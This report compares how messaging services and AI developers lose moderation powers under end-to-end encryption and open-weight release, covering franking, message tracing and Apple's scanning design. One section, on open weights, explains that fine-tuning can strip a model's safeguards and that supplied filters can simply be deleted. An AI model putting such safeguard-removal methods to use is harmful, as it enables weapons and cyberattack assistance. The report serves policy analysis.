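# Preventing misuse without an intermediary: encrypted messaging and open-weight AI models

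## What an intermediary does, and what encryption and open weights take away

Messaging companies and AI companies both try to stop some uses of their services. A messaging company may look for spam or images of child sexual abuse, and an AI company may look for people who want help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computers. Both usually rely on the fact that every message or model request passes through their own computers, where they can inspect it, refuse it and trace it to an account. This makes the company a chokepoint, a party whose systems every use must pass through. Two technologies weaken or remove that ability. End-to-end encryption scrambles messages so that the company carrying them cannot read them. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets people run the model on their own machines without the developer's involvement.

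The chat service Discord shows how much an intermediary can do when it can see what users upload. According to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), the service computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material, held more than 6.3 million of these hashes at the time. If the hashes match, Discord removes the image and passes the case to its staff. If staff confirm the match, Discord permanently bans the user and reports them to NCMEC, which works with the police. Hash matching catches only copies and near-copies of images already in a database, so Discord added a machine-learning model to look for new abuse images, and a person checks what the model finds.

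The AI counterpart is a hosted model, which runs on the company's computers and answers requests sent over the internet. A help page from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes what may happen when a user asks its GPT-5.6 models about biology or cybersecurity. The answer pauses while an automated check runs. If the check finds that the model cannot safely give the answer, the user sees the words "This content can't be shown". After many risky-looking requests from one account, the check may run for a time on everything that account sends, whatever the subject.

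That check is a program separate from the model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes both the monitoring and how OpenAI trains the models themselves to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer only in general terms when a question could serve either medicine or a weapon. The difference between a learned refusal and an outside filter hardly matters to someone using a hosted model, who gets no answer either way, but it matters a great deal once people can run the model on their own computers.

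### Five powers

The companies in these two cases are using five powers, which are easy to run together because one company normally holds them all.

An intermediary can see content. Discord can compute a code from a picture only if it can read the picture, and OpenAI can check a request or an answer only if it has the text. The intermediary can then block the content by deleting the image or withholding the answer.

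A company can also identify the user, at least by account and sometimes by name. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic, another AI developer, had begun asking some users for proof of identity. Most of the value of a report to the authorities comes from identifying the user. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images.

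The fourth power is to exclude. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months. Users filed about 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed about 42,000 bans.

Finally, a company can change the system after something goes wrong or the rules change. In 2026, Discord's image matching mistook square grids, including chessboards, for known harmful pictures, and a bug turned what should have been a temporary pause on uploads into a ban. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reported that about 8,400 accounts were affected. Discord said it had restored them all, though a note that users attached to its announcement disputed this. The company could lift the bans because it still ran the service.

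Most of the other powers depend on the first. A company that cannot see content may still be able to delete a message or close an account, but it needs another way to find out which one.

### End-to-end encryption

Encryption turns a readable message into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. Most online services use some form of encryption, and the important difference is who holds the keys. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three arrangements. Encryption in transit protects a message as it crosses the network, for instance from a phone to the company's server, which then decrypts it. Encryption at rest protects stored data against someone who breaks into the data centre. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the authorized recipients have the keys, not the company in between.

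In WhatsApp, which about three billion people use, encryption works roughly as follows. When someone installs the app, it generates pairs of keys on their phone. The app sends the public key in each pair to WhatsApp's server, which gives it to anyone who wants to write to that person. The private key stays on the phone, and WhatsApp (2016) stated in its technical description that the server never has access to it. The sender's app combines its own private keys with the recipient's public ones to produce a secret that the recipient's phone can also work out but the server cannot. It then encrypts the message with keys derived from that secret. The server stores and delivers the encrypted message, and the recipient's phone decrypts it.

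A dishonest server could try to cheat at the first step by handing out a false public key. To check for this, two people can compare a "safety number" that their apps derive from the keys, as *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (moxie0, 2017) describes.

The encryption covers a message's content but not necessarily its metadata, such as who sent it to whom and when. How much metadata a company holds depends on how it builds its service. WhatsApp told reporters for ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* that it obeys valid legal orders to disclose in real time whom a particular person is messaging. Signal, a rival app, keeps far less. According to Signal's *Government Requests*, when it received a subpoena about two users in 2016, it could produce only when a user had registered and the date they had last connected. In 2026, a grand jury sought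 the same two kinds of record from Signal for 37 phone numbers. Both companies can still identify a user, but WhatsApp can disclose much more about that user.

Encryption also leaves the company in charge of the software. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, a response to a lawsuit alleging that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, secretly reads everyone's messages. Meta writes the app that does the encrypting and does not publish its source code. Green cannot rule out a hidden channel, but thinks one on that scale would almost certainly leave traces in the app, which outsiders can take apart and study. That is a fair reason to doubt the allegation. But encryption does not stop the company from releasing an unwelcome update, so users' protection against one is the likelihood that somebody would notice it.

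Companies use this control openly as well. Instagram, which Meta also owns, had offered optional end-to-end encryption since 2023 but withdrew it on 8 May 2026, citing low use. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* noted that the change lets Instagram read direct messages again. Discord, by contrast, had encrypted nearly all voice and video calls end to end by March 2026, and it completed the change by blocking calls from any app that did not support the new system. It has no current plans to encrypt text the same way, because many of its features rely on the company being able to read it.

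### Open weights and fine-tuning

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. If the developer keeps this file private, other people can use the model only as a hosted service. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the file, so anyone can "download, study, modify, share, and use" the model on their own computers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The term is narrower than "open source", since most such releases leave out the training data and training code.

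Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs only a program to run them and a machine with enough memory. The requests and answers stay on that machine, which doesn't need to be online. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time, that runs on a desktop Mac Studio. Two months earlier, Dent (2026) reported on a smaller one in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

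Someone who has a copy of a model can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. They collect example requests paired with the answers they want. A program runs the model on each example, measures how far its output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the model's answers resemble those in the examples. A clinic might fine-tune a model on the clinic's terminology, and a university might improve one in a language that large companies neglect.

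The same procedure can teach a model to stop refusing, if the examples pair harmful requests with helpful answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. According to the paper, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

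An outside filter is even easier to defeat, because it is a separate program that a user can delete or never start. A developer can still publish one alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is worth doing because it helps everyone who wants a filter.

It is less clear how many people could exploit all this. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes so much computing power and skill that the risk from them lies mostly with well-resourced groups. Meta's desktop release weakens the part of that argument about running a model. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes considerably more computing power than running it, so that barrier probably remains to some degree, at least until someone with the means fine-tunes one and shares the altered file.

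### What remains of the five powers

| Power | Provider of an end-to-end encrypted service | Developer of an open-weight model, over downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| See content | Lost, unless a participant reports a message | Lost |
| Block it | Lost as a response to content; possible on the basis of metadata | Lost; users can delete a filter supplied with the model |
| Identify the user | Kept, to the extent that the service holds account data and metadata | Lost |
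| Exclude the user | Kept | Lost |
| Change the system later | Kept, through app updates | Lost; users may ignore a new version |

An encrypted service can no longer see what people send, so it cannot block a message for its content. Its other moderation functions remain. Kamara and colleagues divide moderation into six phases: writing the rules, detecting violations, evaluating them, acting on them, hearing appeals and educating users. The technical proposals they reviewed for encrypted services all concern detection. A provider that learns of abuse in another way can act on it much as before. According to *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023), providers mainly rely on user reports and unusual patterns in metadata.

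Nothing similar remains in the right-hand column. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do, including limiting how fast someone uses it, investigating abuse, revoking access and shutting the model down, and notes that none of these measures work on a downloaded copy. The developer may not know that the copy exists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the public release of weights as the critical boundary because the developer can no longer update filters or close accounts after it. A developer that also offers the model as a hosted service keeps its powers over that service, but a user it bans can download the weights.

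Encrypted messaging and open-weight models also differ in whether someone else is there to report misuse. The recipient of a threatening message can complain about it, but a person using a model alone on their own computer has no correspondent who could do so. The difference is smaller when willing participants exchange illegal images, because nobody in the conversation wants to report them. This is one reason the argument over encrypted messaging so often focuses on these images.

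### What people gain

Neither technology exists to evade moderation. If a company can read three billion people's messages, others can obtain them from the company. Green lists hackers, state-sponsored attackers and governments among those who might. End-to-end encryption protects against them even when the provider is careless or under legal pressure, and it keeps the provider from mining conversations for advertising or AI training. Kamara and colleagues add that, besides keeping messages confidential, encryption can assure a recipient that a message comes from its apparent sender (authenticity) and that nobody altered it on the way (integrity).

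Open weights help researchers, because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, and outsiders can test a developer's claims more thoroughly when they hold the model themselves. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release enabled independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced. People can also run open-weight models on their own hardware, which helps if their data must stay on site or their internet connection is poor. They can fine-tune the models for languages and professions that a large company might not serve. Open weights also let more people build and study AI outside a few rich firms and countries. Tse and colleagues describe these benefits at length, though one of the two organizations behind their framework, Z.AI, has a stake in the matter because it releases open models.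 But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable systems, acknowledges nearly all the same benefits.

In both cases, the benefit and the difficulty have the same source. Encryption keeps a journalist's messages from the provider in the same way it keeps a criminal's, and the access that lets a researcher study a model's internals also lets someone else remove its refusals. Any substitute for the intermediary therefore has to go elsewhere, perhaps in something each company still controls. The messaging provider writes the app, so it could have the phone check content before encrypting it, which is called client-side scanning. The model's developer controls the weights until it publishes them, so it could try to build the restriction into them. Can a restriction built into the device or the model hold when the person who has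 it wants to remove the restriction?

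## What a messaging provider can do without reading messages

User reporting lets a messaging provider learn of abuse without building anything new into the phone, because anyone in a conversation can read the messages and show them to the provider. The recipient of a threat presses a report button, their app sends the provider a readable copy of the message, and the provider decides what to do about the sender.

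Small design choices, including the wording of menus, matter a lot for whether people can and do report abuse. Someone could send a threat and then edit it, or set it to vanish. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) says that users can edit a message for fifteen minutes, but the recipient can still report abuse in an edited message. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016), which describes Messenger's first encrypted mode, explains that the app hides a disappearing message when its time runs out but deletes it slightly later, so that the recipient can still report it. Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021) describes adding an "involves a child" option that helps move a report up the queue, and gives a figure of close to 50% yearly growth in reporting. Meta wanted more reports, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them were sound.

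Encryption makes user reports harder to verify. The company behind an ordinary service can compare a report with its own copy of the conversation, but on an encrypted service it has no copy. Bob could make up a threat, attribute it to Alice, and report her for it.

### Message franking

Facebook's solution was message franking, in which the company stamps every message in transit without reading it. A Facebook talk listed by the Oxford Mathematical Institute compares this to franking physical mail.

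The scheme relies on a standard function called HMAC, which turns a message and a key into a short code, or tag. The same key and message always give the same tag. Nobody can feasibly compute the tag without the key, or find a different message and key that produce it. As Facebook describes the process, it goes like this when Alice writes to Bob:

1. Alice's app picks a random number N, adds it to the message to form M, and computes a tag T = HMAC(N, M). It encrypts M, which includes N, and sends T alongside the encrypted message.
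2. Facebook cannot read M or N, but it can see T. It computes a second tag, R = HMAC(K, T + context), where K is a key that only Facebook holds and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. It passes everything on to Bob.
3. Bob's app decrypts the message, finds N, and checks that T is correct. If it isn't, the app discards the message without showing it.
4. If Bob reports the message, his app sends Facebook M, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T and then R. If its R matches the one in the report, the message really did come from Alice's account.

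The first tag is what cryptographers call a commitment. It fixes the message's content without revealing it. Without the random number, Facebook could guess the message by computing tags for a few million likely texts and looking for matches.

A franking scheme has to stop two kinds of cheating. The first is reporting a message that was never sent. To frame Alice this way, Bob would have to forge a tag under Facebook's secret key or find a second message that fits a tag Alice really sent. Protection against this is called receiver binding. The second is sending a message that can't be reported, which Alice might try to do by attaching a false tag so that Bob's report fails. Step 3 is meant to provide protection against this, called sender binding, by ensuring that Bob never sees a message whose tag is wrong.

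Facebook's original design failed on the second count. To save time, Facebook encrypted pictures and videos separately with a faster cipher, and put only the key and a hash of the encrypted file into the franked message. *Fast Message Franking* (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) showed that a malicious user could send an objectionable image that the recipient was unable to report. The attack worked because the cipher lets a sender construct one encrypted file that opens as different pictures under different keys. The paper also presents a replacement that commits to the content and needs only one pass of a standard hash function, so speed is now a weak reason to use a cipher that lacks this protection.

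Franking weakens deniability. Protocols such as Signal's let two people talk without either gaining cryptographic proof of what the other said, so if Bob leaks a message, Alice can say he made it up. Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on moderating encrypted services, point out that franking removes deniability against the provider but keeps it against everyone else. A newspaper that obtains Bob's message and both tags cannot check the second tag because it lacks Facebook's key. Alice's deniability therefore depends on Facebook keeping that key secret and declining to vouch for leaked messages.

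Kamara and colleagues think reporting does not weaken end-to-end encryption, since a participant chooses to disclose the message. They also note that franking helps the person reporting, because someone who receives an illegal image can use it to show that they were the image's recipient and not its source. Some encrypted services, they add, have no franking.

Moderators usually need to see the messages around a reported one, so even a perfect check on single messages can mislead them. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives an example in which Bob appears to mock a loss that Alice has just mentioned, because her report leaves out the earlier message he was answering. Timestamps don't show which message he was answering, because he may have sent his reply before Alice's news reached his phone.

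Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the server count how many messages each person in a two-person conversation has sent and received, which takes four counters. Whenever someone sends or receives a message, the server issues a stamped receipt with the current counts. If Alice later reports any selection of messages, the receipts show who had seen what at each point and how many messages are missing, while the missing ones stay private. Alice can also include her own messages, which earlier schemes did not allow. Namavari and Ristenpart proved the design secure under standard assumptions, and it seems to add little overhead, though a large service would have to synchronize the counters across its servers or store them on users' phones.

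### Metadata and account behaviour

Users can report abuse only after they have received it. A provider can sometimes act earlier, without reading any messages, by looking at how an account behaves. An account that writes to five hundred strangers on the day it was created is probably sending spam.

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of online services about these methods. Thirteen people responded on behalf of services that included WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram's messaging. Nine said their service used metadata against abuse. All nine looked at IP addresses, account names and how often an account took actions, and eight looked at the account's age and earlier reports against it. All nine used metadata to find spam and bots, and eight used it to find child sexual abuse imagery, but only two used it for hate speech. This is roughly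 what one would expect, because spam has a recognizable sending pattern that insults lack.

Several respondents treated metadata as a reason for a human moderator to examine an account more closely. On an encrypted service, the moderator has little else to examine unless someone has filed a report. Without a report, the company must either leave the account alone or act on the pattern in the metadata. Meta's *Connect with confidence* describes machine learning that finds and disables accounts engaged in inappropriate interactions with children. Disabling an account on such evidence may well be justified, but it gives the police much less evidence than a matched image would.

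Banned users may also have trouble getting their cases heard. In April 2026, the Delhi High Court disposed of a batch of petitions over banned WhatsApp accounts by sending the petitioners to the grievance procedure in India's internet rules (LiveLaw, *Delhi High Court Directs Advocates To Approach Appellate Panel Under IT Rules*, 2026).

Providers can make abuse harder without detecting it. For example, three of the seven group-messaging services in Pfefferkorn's survey limited how widely people could forward a message. Some researchers have proposed requiring senders to pay a small fee or use a little computing time for each message. This would deter spam, which is only worthwhile in bulk, but hardly any other kind of abuse.

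Research gives little indication of how much abuse these methods catch. Scheffler and Mayer searched more than 5,000 papers and analysed 119 that described a way to moderate encrypted content. Excluding systems for monitoring company networks, a third of the designs relied on user reports and 14% used metadata about content. Scheffler and Mayer knew of no quantitative study comparing how well the approaches work against different kinds of abuse in encrypted settings.

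### Tracing a forwarded message

When a user reports a message, the provider learns who sent it to them. If the message is a rumour or a scam that has been forwarded many times, that sender may be a relative who believed it, and the provider would rather know who sent it first.

In 2019 the cryptographers Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart designed a system that lets a provider trace a reported message back through the people who forwarded it. In an example from Scheffler and Mayer, Ann sends a message to Ben and Carl, Ben forwards it to Dora, Carl forwards it to Eve, and Eve reports it. In one version of the system, the provider learns the path from Ann through Carl to Eve. A second version also reveals a branch off that path, such as Ann's message to Ben.

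Either version exposes Carl, who may only have passed something on. In the 2021 design by Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, the provider learns only that Ann was the source. A user who receives the same message from two people also can't tell whether both copies were forwarded along the same path. Under another proposal, by Liu and colleagues, the provider can see an item only after enough users have reported it, which limits disclosure to material that has spread widely.

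All of these methods trace a message only through uses of the forward button. Someone who saves a picture and sends it afresh starts a new chain, so the "source" may be the first person to copy it in from another app. A determined propagandist can arrange for someone else to be identified as the source, but an ordinary whistle-blower is less likely to know about the system and may not take that precaution.

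India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 make tracing a legal duty for large services that mainly provide messaging. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, Rule 4(2) requires them to make it possible to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or other competent authority orders it. Services had to comply by 25 May 2021, and WhatsApp sued in the Delhi High Court that month.

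WhatsApp argues that rule 4(2) would force it to break end-to-end encryption and would violate its users' rights to privacy and free speech. It asked the Delhi High Court to declare the rule unconstitutional and beyond what the underlying Act permits, and to rule out criminal liability for not complying, as reported in Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*. India's Supreme Court transferred related challenges from several other high courts to Delhi in March 2024, according to Supreme Today's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules* (2024). The dispute appears undecided, although Indian courts apply other parts of the same rules.

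WhatsApp's claim that tracing breaks encryption is too strong if it means that tracing is impossible without reading every message, since the academic designs suggest that a provider could trace some messages without being able to read the rest. But those designs release information only when someone who has the message hands it over, and Indian authorities would not always have such a person. The provider would also have to prepare every message for tracing in advance, since it cannot know which one a court will ask about. Everyone would then write knowing they could be identified later, which is a loss of privacy even if the text stays secret.

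### Which methods work for which abuse

Pfefferkorn asked respondents which of three methods their service found most useful against each of twelve kinds of abuse. The table shows how many chose each method for eight of those kinds of abuse. The remaining respondents did not know, declined to answer or said the question did not apply.

| Kind of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports |
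|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 7 |

User reports ranked first or tied for first in every category except child sexual abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn infers that encryption should hinder the detection of that imagery most and the detection of other abuse considerably less, because providers can still use reports and metadata.

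I would put limited weight on the exact numbers.

 

Thirteen people answered, many of them recruited through the author's professional contacts, and the survey did not define "most useful". Three ran or worked on small sites, such as a link-sharing forum with 2,000 monthly users, and these count as much in the table as WhatsApp. Among the ten large services, slightly more chose scanning than reports for phishing, and more chose metadata than reports for bots. The top choice stays the same for harassment (reports, chosen by four of the ten) and for child sexual abuse imagery (scanning, chosen by six).

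User reports might be more useful if reporting tools were better. Of the twelve services with in-app reporting, eleven let people report spam but only eight let them report child sexual abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn also cites a survey by Thorn, a child-safety organization, in which most minors were confident that they knew how to use reporting tools but fewer than half had used them to report a potentially harmful encounter. However, wider reporting also brings in more unhelpful reports. When Twitter tried letting users report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable.

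### When nobody objects

Reporting works only if a recipient objects to the material. Targets of harassment usually do, and spam reaches so many people that a few are bound to complain. But people who willingly trade abuse images don't report each other, and a child being groomed by an adult may not recognize what is happening or may be afraid to tell anyone. Franking doesn't help in these last two cases because it only authenticates reports that someone has made.

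User reporting may still catch some abuse images, because not everyone who receives one wants it. Pfefferkorn cites a small study by Facebook researchers in which people who shared such images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage or as a sick joke, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one. Some of their recipients would presumably report the image if the app made it easy. Reporting would still miss exchanges between people who both want the images, which are the ones investigators most want to find.

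Scheffler and Mayer observe that two cooperating users with enough skill can also defeat scanning by encrypting a file themselves before giving it to the messaging app, and that no detection system could then recognize the file without breaking encryption generally. They suspect most offenders would not take the trouble, but know of no research on the question.

### Withdrawing encryption

A provider can stop using end-to-end encryption if it finds these methods inadequate or decides that encryption isn't worth the effort. Instagram stopped in May 2026. According to Help Net Security, Meta told users with affected chats that it would send them instructions for downloading anything they wanted to keep.

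Meta's stated reason for ending encrypted messaging on Instagram was that "very few people were opting in". Sifaoui (2026) replies in *Built to fail* that Instagram had left the feature off by default and offered it only in some regions, so low use was predictable. This seems right. On Messenger, Meta had made encryption the default in 2023, so users did not need to find a setting. Low use might still be a sensible reason to stop maintaining a feature, but it is poor evidence that users did not want private messages.

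Police and child-protection groups had opposed Meta's encryption plans for years, according to Dawn's *Instagram terminates end-to-end encryption on DMs citing 'lack of use'* (2026). Meta said it removed the encryption from Instagram DMs because of low use, and it is unclear whether that opposition also played a part. TikTok has also decided against end-to-end encryption for its messages, according to Gioino's *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026).

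Withdrawing encryption lets Instagram scan for known abuse images again, the one task for which Pfefferkorn's respondents clearly preferred scanning. It also exposes the private messages of everyone who had turned encryption on, while people with something to hide can move to WhatsApp in a minute or two.

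## How scanning on the user's device works

Client-side scanning would let a messaging company look for known abuse images even though it cannot read the messages it carries. Software checks a picture on the sender's phone before encryption, or on the recipient's phone after decryption. The basic check is the same one Discord runs on its own servers, but it runs on the user's device.

### Turning a picture into a short code

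An ordinary cryptographic hash works poorly for this because changing one pixel of a picture changes the hash completely. That is useful for checking that a file is unchanged, but apps routinely shrink and recompress pictures, so a copy that looks identical to a person often has a different hash.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed so that similar-looking images get similar codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple example. A program converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and averages the brightness within each square. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all 25. For Ofcom's picture, the result is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

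Suppose this code is on a list of known images and somebody sends a recompressed copy of the picture. One square was close to the average, and compression has moved it to the other side, so the copy's code is 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011. The phone compares the two codes and finds one differing bit. The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance. If the software treats a distance of up to three as a match, the copy matches. An unrelated picture would typically differ in about twelve of the 25 bits.

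Raising the threshold catches more heavily edited copies, but also flags more innocent pictures. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, about one unrelated picture in 13,000 would fall within three bits of any given 25-bit code. Against a list of a million codes, practically every picture would match at least one. Real systems therefore use longer codes, such as the 256 bits of Meta's PDQ. They also need people to check matches. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* tells providers to consider how they have tuned the matching when deciding how much to check.

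Matching codes mean that two pictures look alike overall, not that they show the same thing. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photos of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photos of the same hamburger should not.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of device scanning by fourteen security researchers, describes the steps before and after this comparison. The provider chooses a hash function and gives it to an organization that may legally hold the images, such as NCMEC. The organization returns a list of codes, which the provider installs on phones through a software update. When a phone finds a match, the software might warn the user, refuse to send the picture, or report the match to the provider, whose staff may review it before telling the police.

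A provider that wants reports can't put a readable list on every phone, because people could test their pictures against it and alter the ones that match. It also needs some protection against accidental matches. Apple tried to solve both problems in 2021.

### Apple's design for iCloud Photos

In *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), Apple announced a system to find known abuse images in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Abelson and colleagues call it the first concrete design for client-side scanning. It applied only to photos that a device was about to upload, not to messages. If a user turned iCloud Photos off, the phone would not hash any pictures.

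Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) pointed out that Apple could have scanned iCloud photos on its servers instead of on the phone, because the photos were not end-to-end encrypted at the time. It guessed that Apple planned to encrypt them later and wanted to have an answer ready for concerns about abuse images.

Apple does not hold the images, so child-safety organizations would compute the codes and supply the list. In its security review, Apple (2021) promised to use a code only if at least two organizations under different governments had supplied it, so that no single government could add a code for some other kind of image.

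**The blinded database.** Apple would blind each code by combining it with a secret number, then include the results in a table in the phone's operating system. It would fill the empty rows with random values so that nobody could tell which rows were in use. The phone would hold the whole table but could not read the codes or test a picture against them.

**NeuralHash** is Apple's perceptual hash. It uses a neural network to reduce a picture to numbers, then converts the numbers to a code made of bits. A copy that has been slightly cropped, resized or turned black and white is supposed to get the same code as the original. Abelson and colleagues note that Microsoft's PhotoDNA accepts codes that are close, while NeuralHash requires them to be identical. All of the Apple system's tolerance for editing therefore comes from the hash function.

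**Private set intersection** finds the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Apple's version uses elliptic curves, on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but infeasible to work out the number from the result. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) gives the full protocol. To describe its core, let x be a code on Apple's list and y the code of the user's photo. H is a function that turns a code into a point, G is a public point, and α is Apple's secret number.

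1. Apple puts P = αH(x) in the table and also supplies L = αG.
2. The phone picks two random numbers, β and γ. It computes Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL. It encrypts some information about the photo with a key made from S, and sends Apple the result together with Q, but not S.
3. Apple computes αQ, which equals βαH(y) + γL. If x and y are the same code, then αH(y) is P, so αQ equals S and Apple has the key. If they differ, αQ is an unrelated point and the decryption fails.

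The phone does the same work whether or not a photo matches, so the result isn't available to the phone or its user. The codes must be equal, because if a single bit differs, Apple gets the wrong key.

The encrypted package that goes with each photo is called a safety voucher. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) describes its two layers. The inner layer holds the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. The phone locks this layer with a key that it uses for all the user's vouchers. The outer layer, which the key from S opens, holds the locked inner layer and one share of the inner key. A single match therefore gives Apple one share and an inner layer it still can't open.

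A straight line can illustrate threshold secret sharing. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points fix the line and reveal the secret. Curves of higher degree take more points to fix, so a designer can choose how many shares are needed to reveal the secret. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches.

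Apple could still have counted how many outer layers it opened. To keep this count from revealing the number of true matches, the phone would replace some real vouchers with synthetic ones that look like matches but contain no usable share. Apple's review says that its servers could not then count an account's true matches below the threshold. But Educated Guesswork says that the number of vouchers that open is still an upper limit on true matches, and that anyone who knew how often phones made synthetic vouchers could estimate the true number.

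**Human review.** Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open the inner layers of the matching vouchers. A server would check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent perceptual hash, and an Apple employee would look at those that still matched. The reviewer would have no original to compare them with and would only confirm that they showed child sexual abuse. Apple would then disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, and the user could appeal.

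| Stage | What the phone or user learns | What Apple learns through the system |
|---|---|---|
| Apple builds the list | Nothing | The listed codes, but not the images |
| The phone receives the blinded table | At most, the length of the list | Nothing |
| The phone makes a voucher | The photo's code, but not whether it matches | Nothing yet |
| Apple tries the vouchers, below the threshold | Nothing | Which vouchers open, including an unknown number of synthetic ones |
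| The account passes the threshold | Nothing | The code and a low-resolution copy of each matching photo |
| An employee reviews the copies | Nothing, unless Apple disables the account | Whether the pictures show abuse |

Pinkas checked and confirmed the security proofs. The proofs cover what the phone and the server can learn from each other, but not whether the list and the phone's software are trustworthy. Users would have to trust Apple on both, although it offered outside audits of the list and a published fingerprint of the database that users could compare with the one on their phone. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* questions the value of this comparison because the phone itself computes the fingerprint it shows the user.

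### Why Apple chose thirty matches

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. It found none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To set the threshold for flagging an account, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photos and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

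If each photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a library of 20,000 photos will have 0.02 false matches on average. A system that acted on a single match would therefore wrongly flag about 2% of such libraries. The chance of at least two false matches is about one in 5,000, and the chance of thirty or more is about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴, which is effectively zero.

For this library, a threshold of six would meet Apple's target. Apple chose thirty because it assumed a library bigger than any that existed. It didn't publish the assumed size, but working backwards from thirty with the same arithmetic gives roughly six million photos.

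All of this assumes that false matches are independent, meaning that one photo's false match doesn't make another's more likely. In real photo libraries they are not independent, because people take bursts of nearly identical pictures and save the same picture more than once, and a perceptual hash is designed to give such pictures the same code. For example, forty almost identical photos of a birthday cake might all get the same code. If that code happens to be on the list, the account has forty false matches at once. The chance of this is about one in a million for a single burst, a million times Apple's target.

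Bhowmick and colleagues recognized part of this problem, which is that a picture copied separately onto two of a user's devices counts twice towards the threshold. They write that Apple handles this outside the cryptographic protocol, but do not explain how. A good filter for duplicates would restore much of the safety margin. Without one, thirty saved copies of a single listed image would also look like the "collection" that Apple said it was searching for. In the birthday-cake case, the second hash or the reviewer would probably stop a false report, though a stranger might have looked at the photos by then.

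Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* raises a different doubt, about the measured error rate. The rate depends on how many codes are on the list, which Apple had not disclosed, and on what kinds of photos people have. The paper also considers 100 million photos a small test, since WhatsApp users were already sending 4.5 billion a day in 2017. This seems the weaker objection, because three errors in 100 million is good evidence that the true rate is well below one in a million, provided that the test photos resemble the ones people store. Nobody outside Apple could check whether they did. The calculation also covers only accidental matches, and someone can defeat it by deliberately making innocent pictures with matching codes.

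### Known images, new images and conversations

Apple's system was built for the easiest of three detection tasks, recognizing a picture that somebody has already identified as illegal. Whether two pictures match has a definite answer, which a reviewer with access to the original could check by comparing them. Like Discord's hash matching, the system would miss newly made images, which may mean that a child is being abused now.

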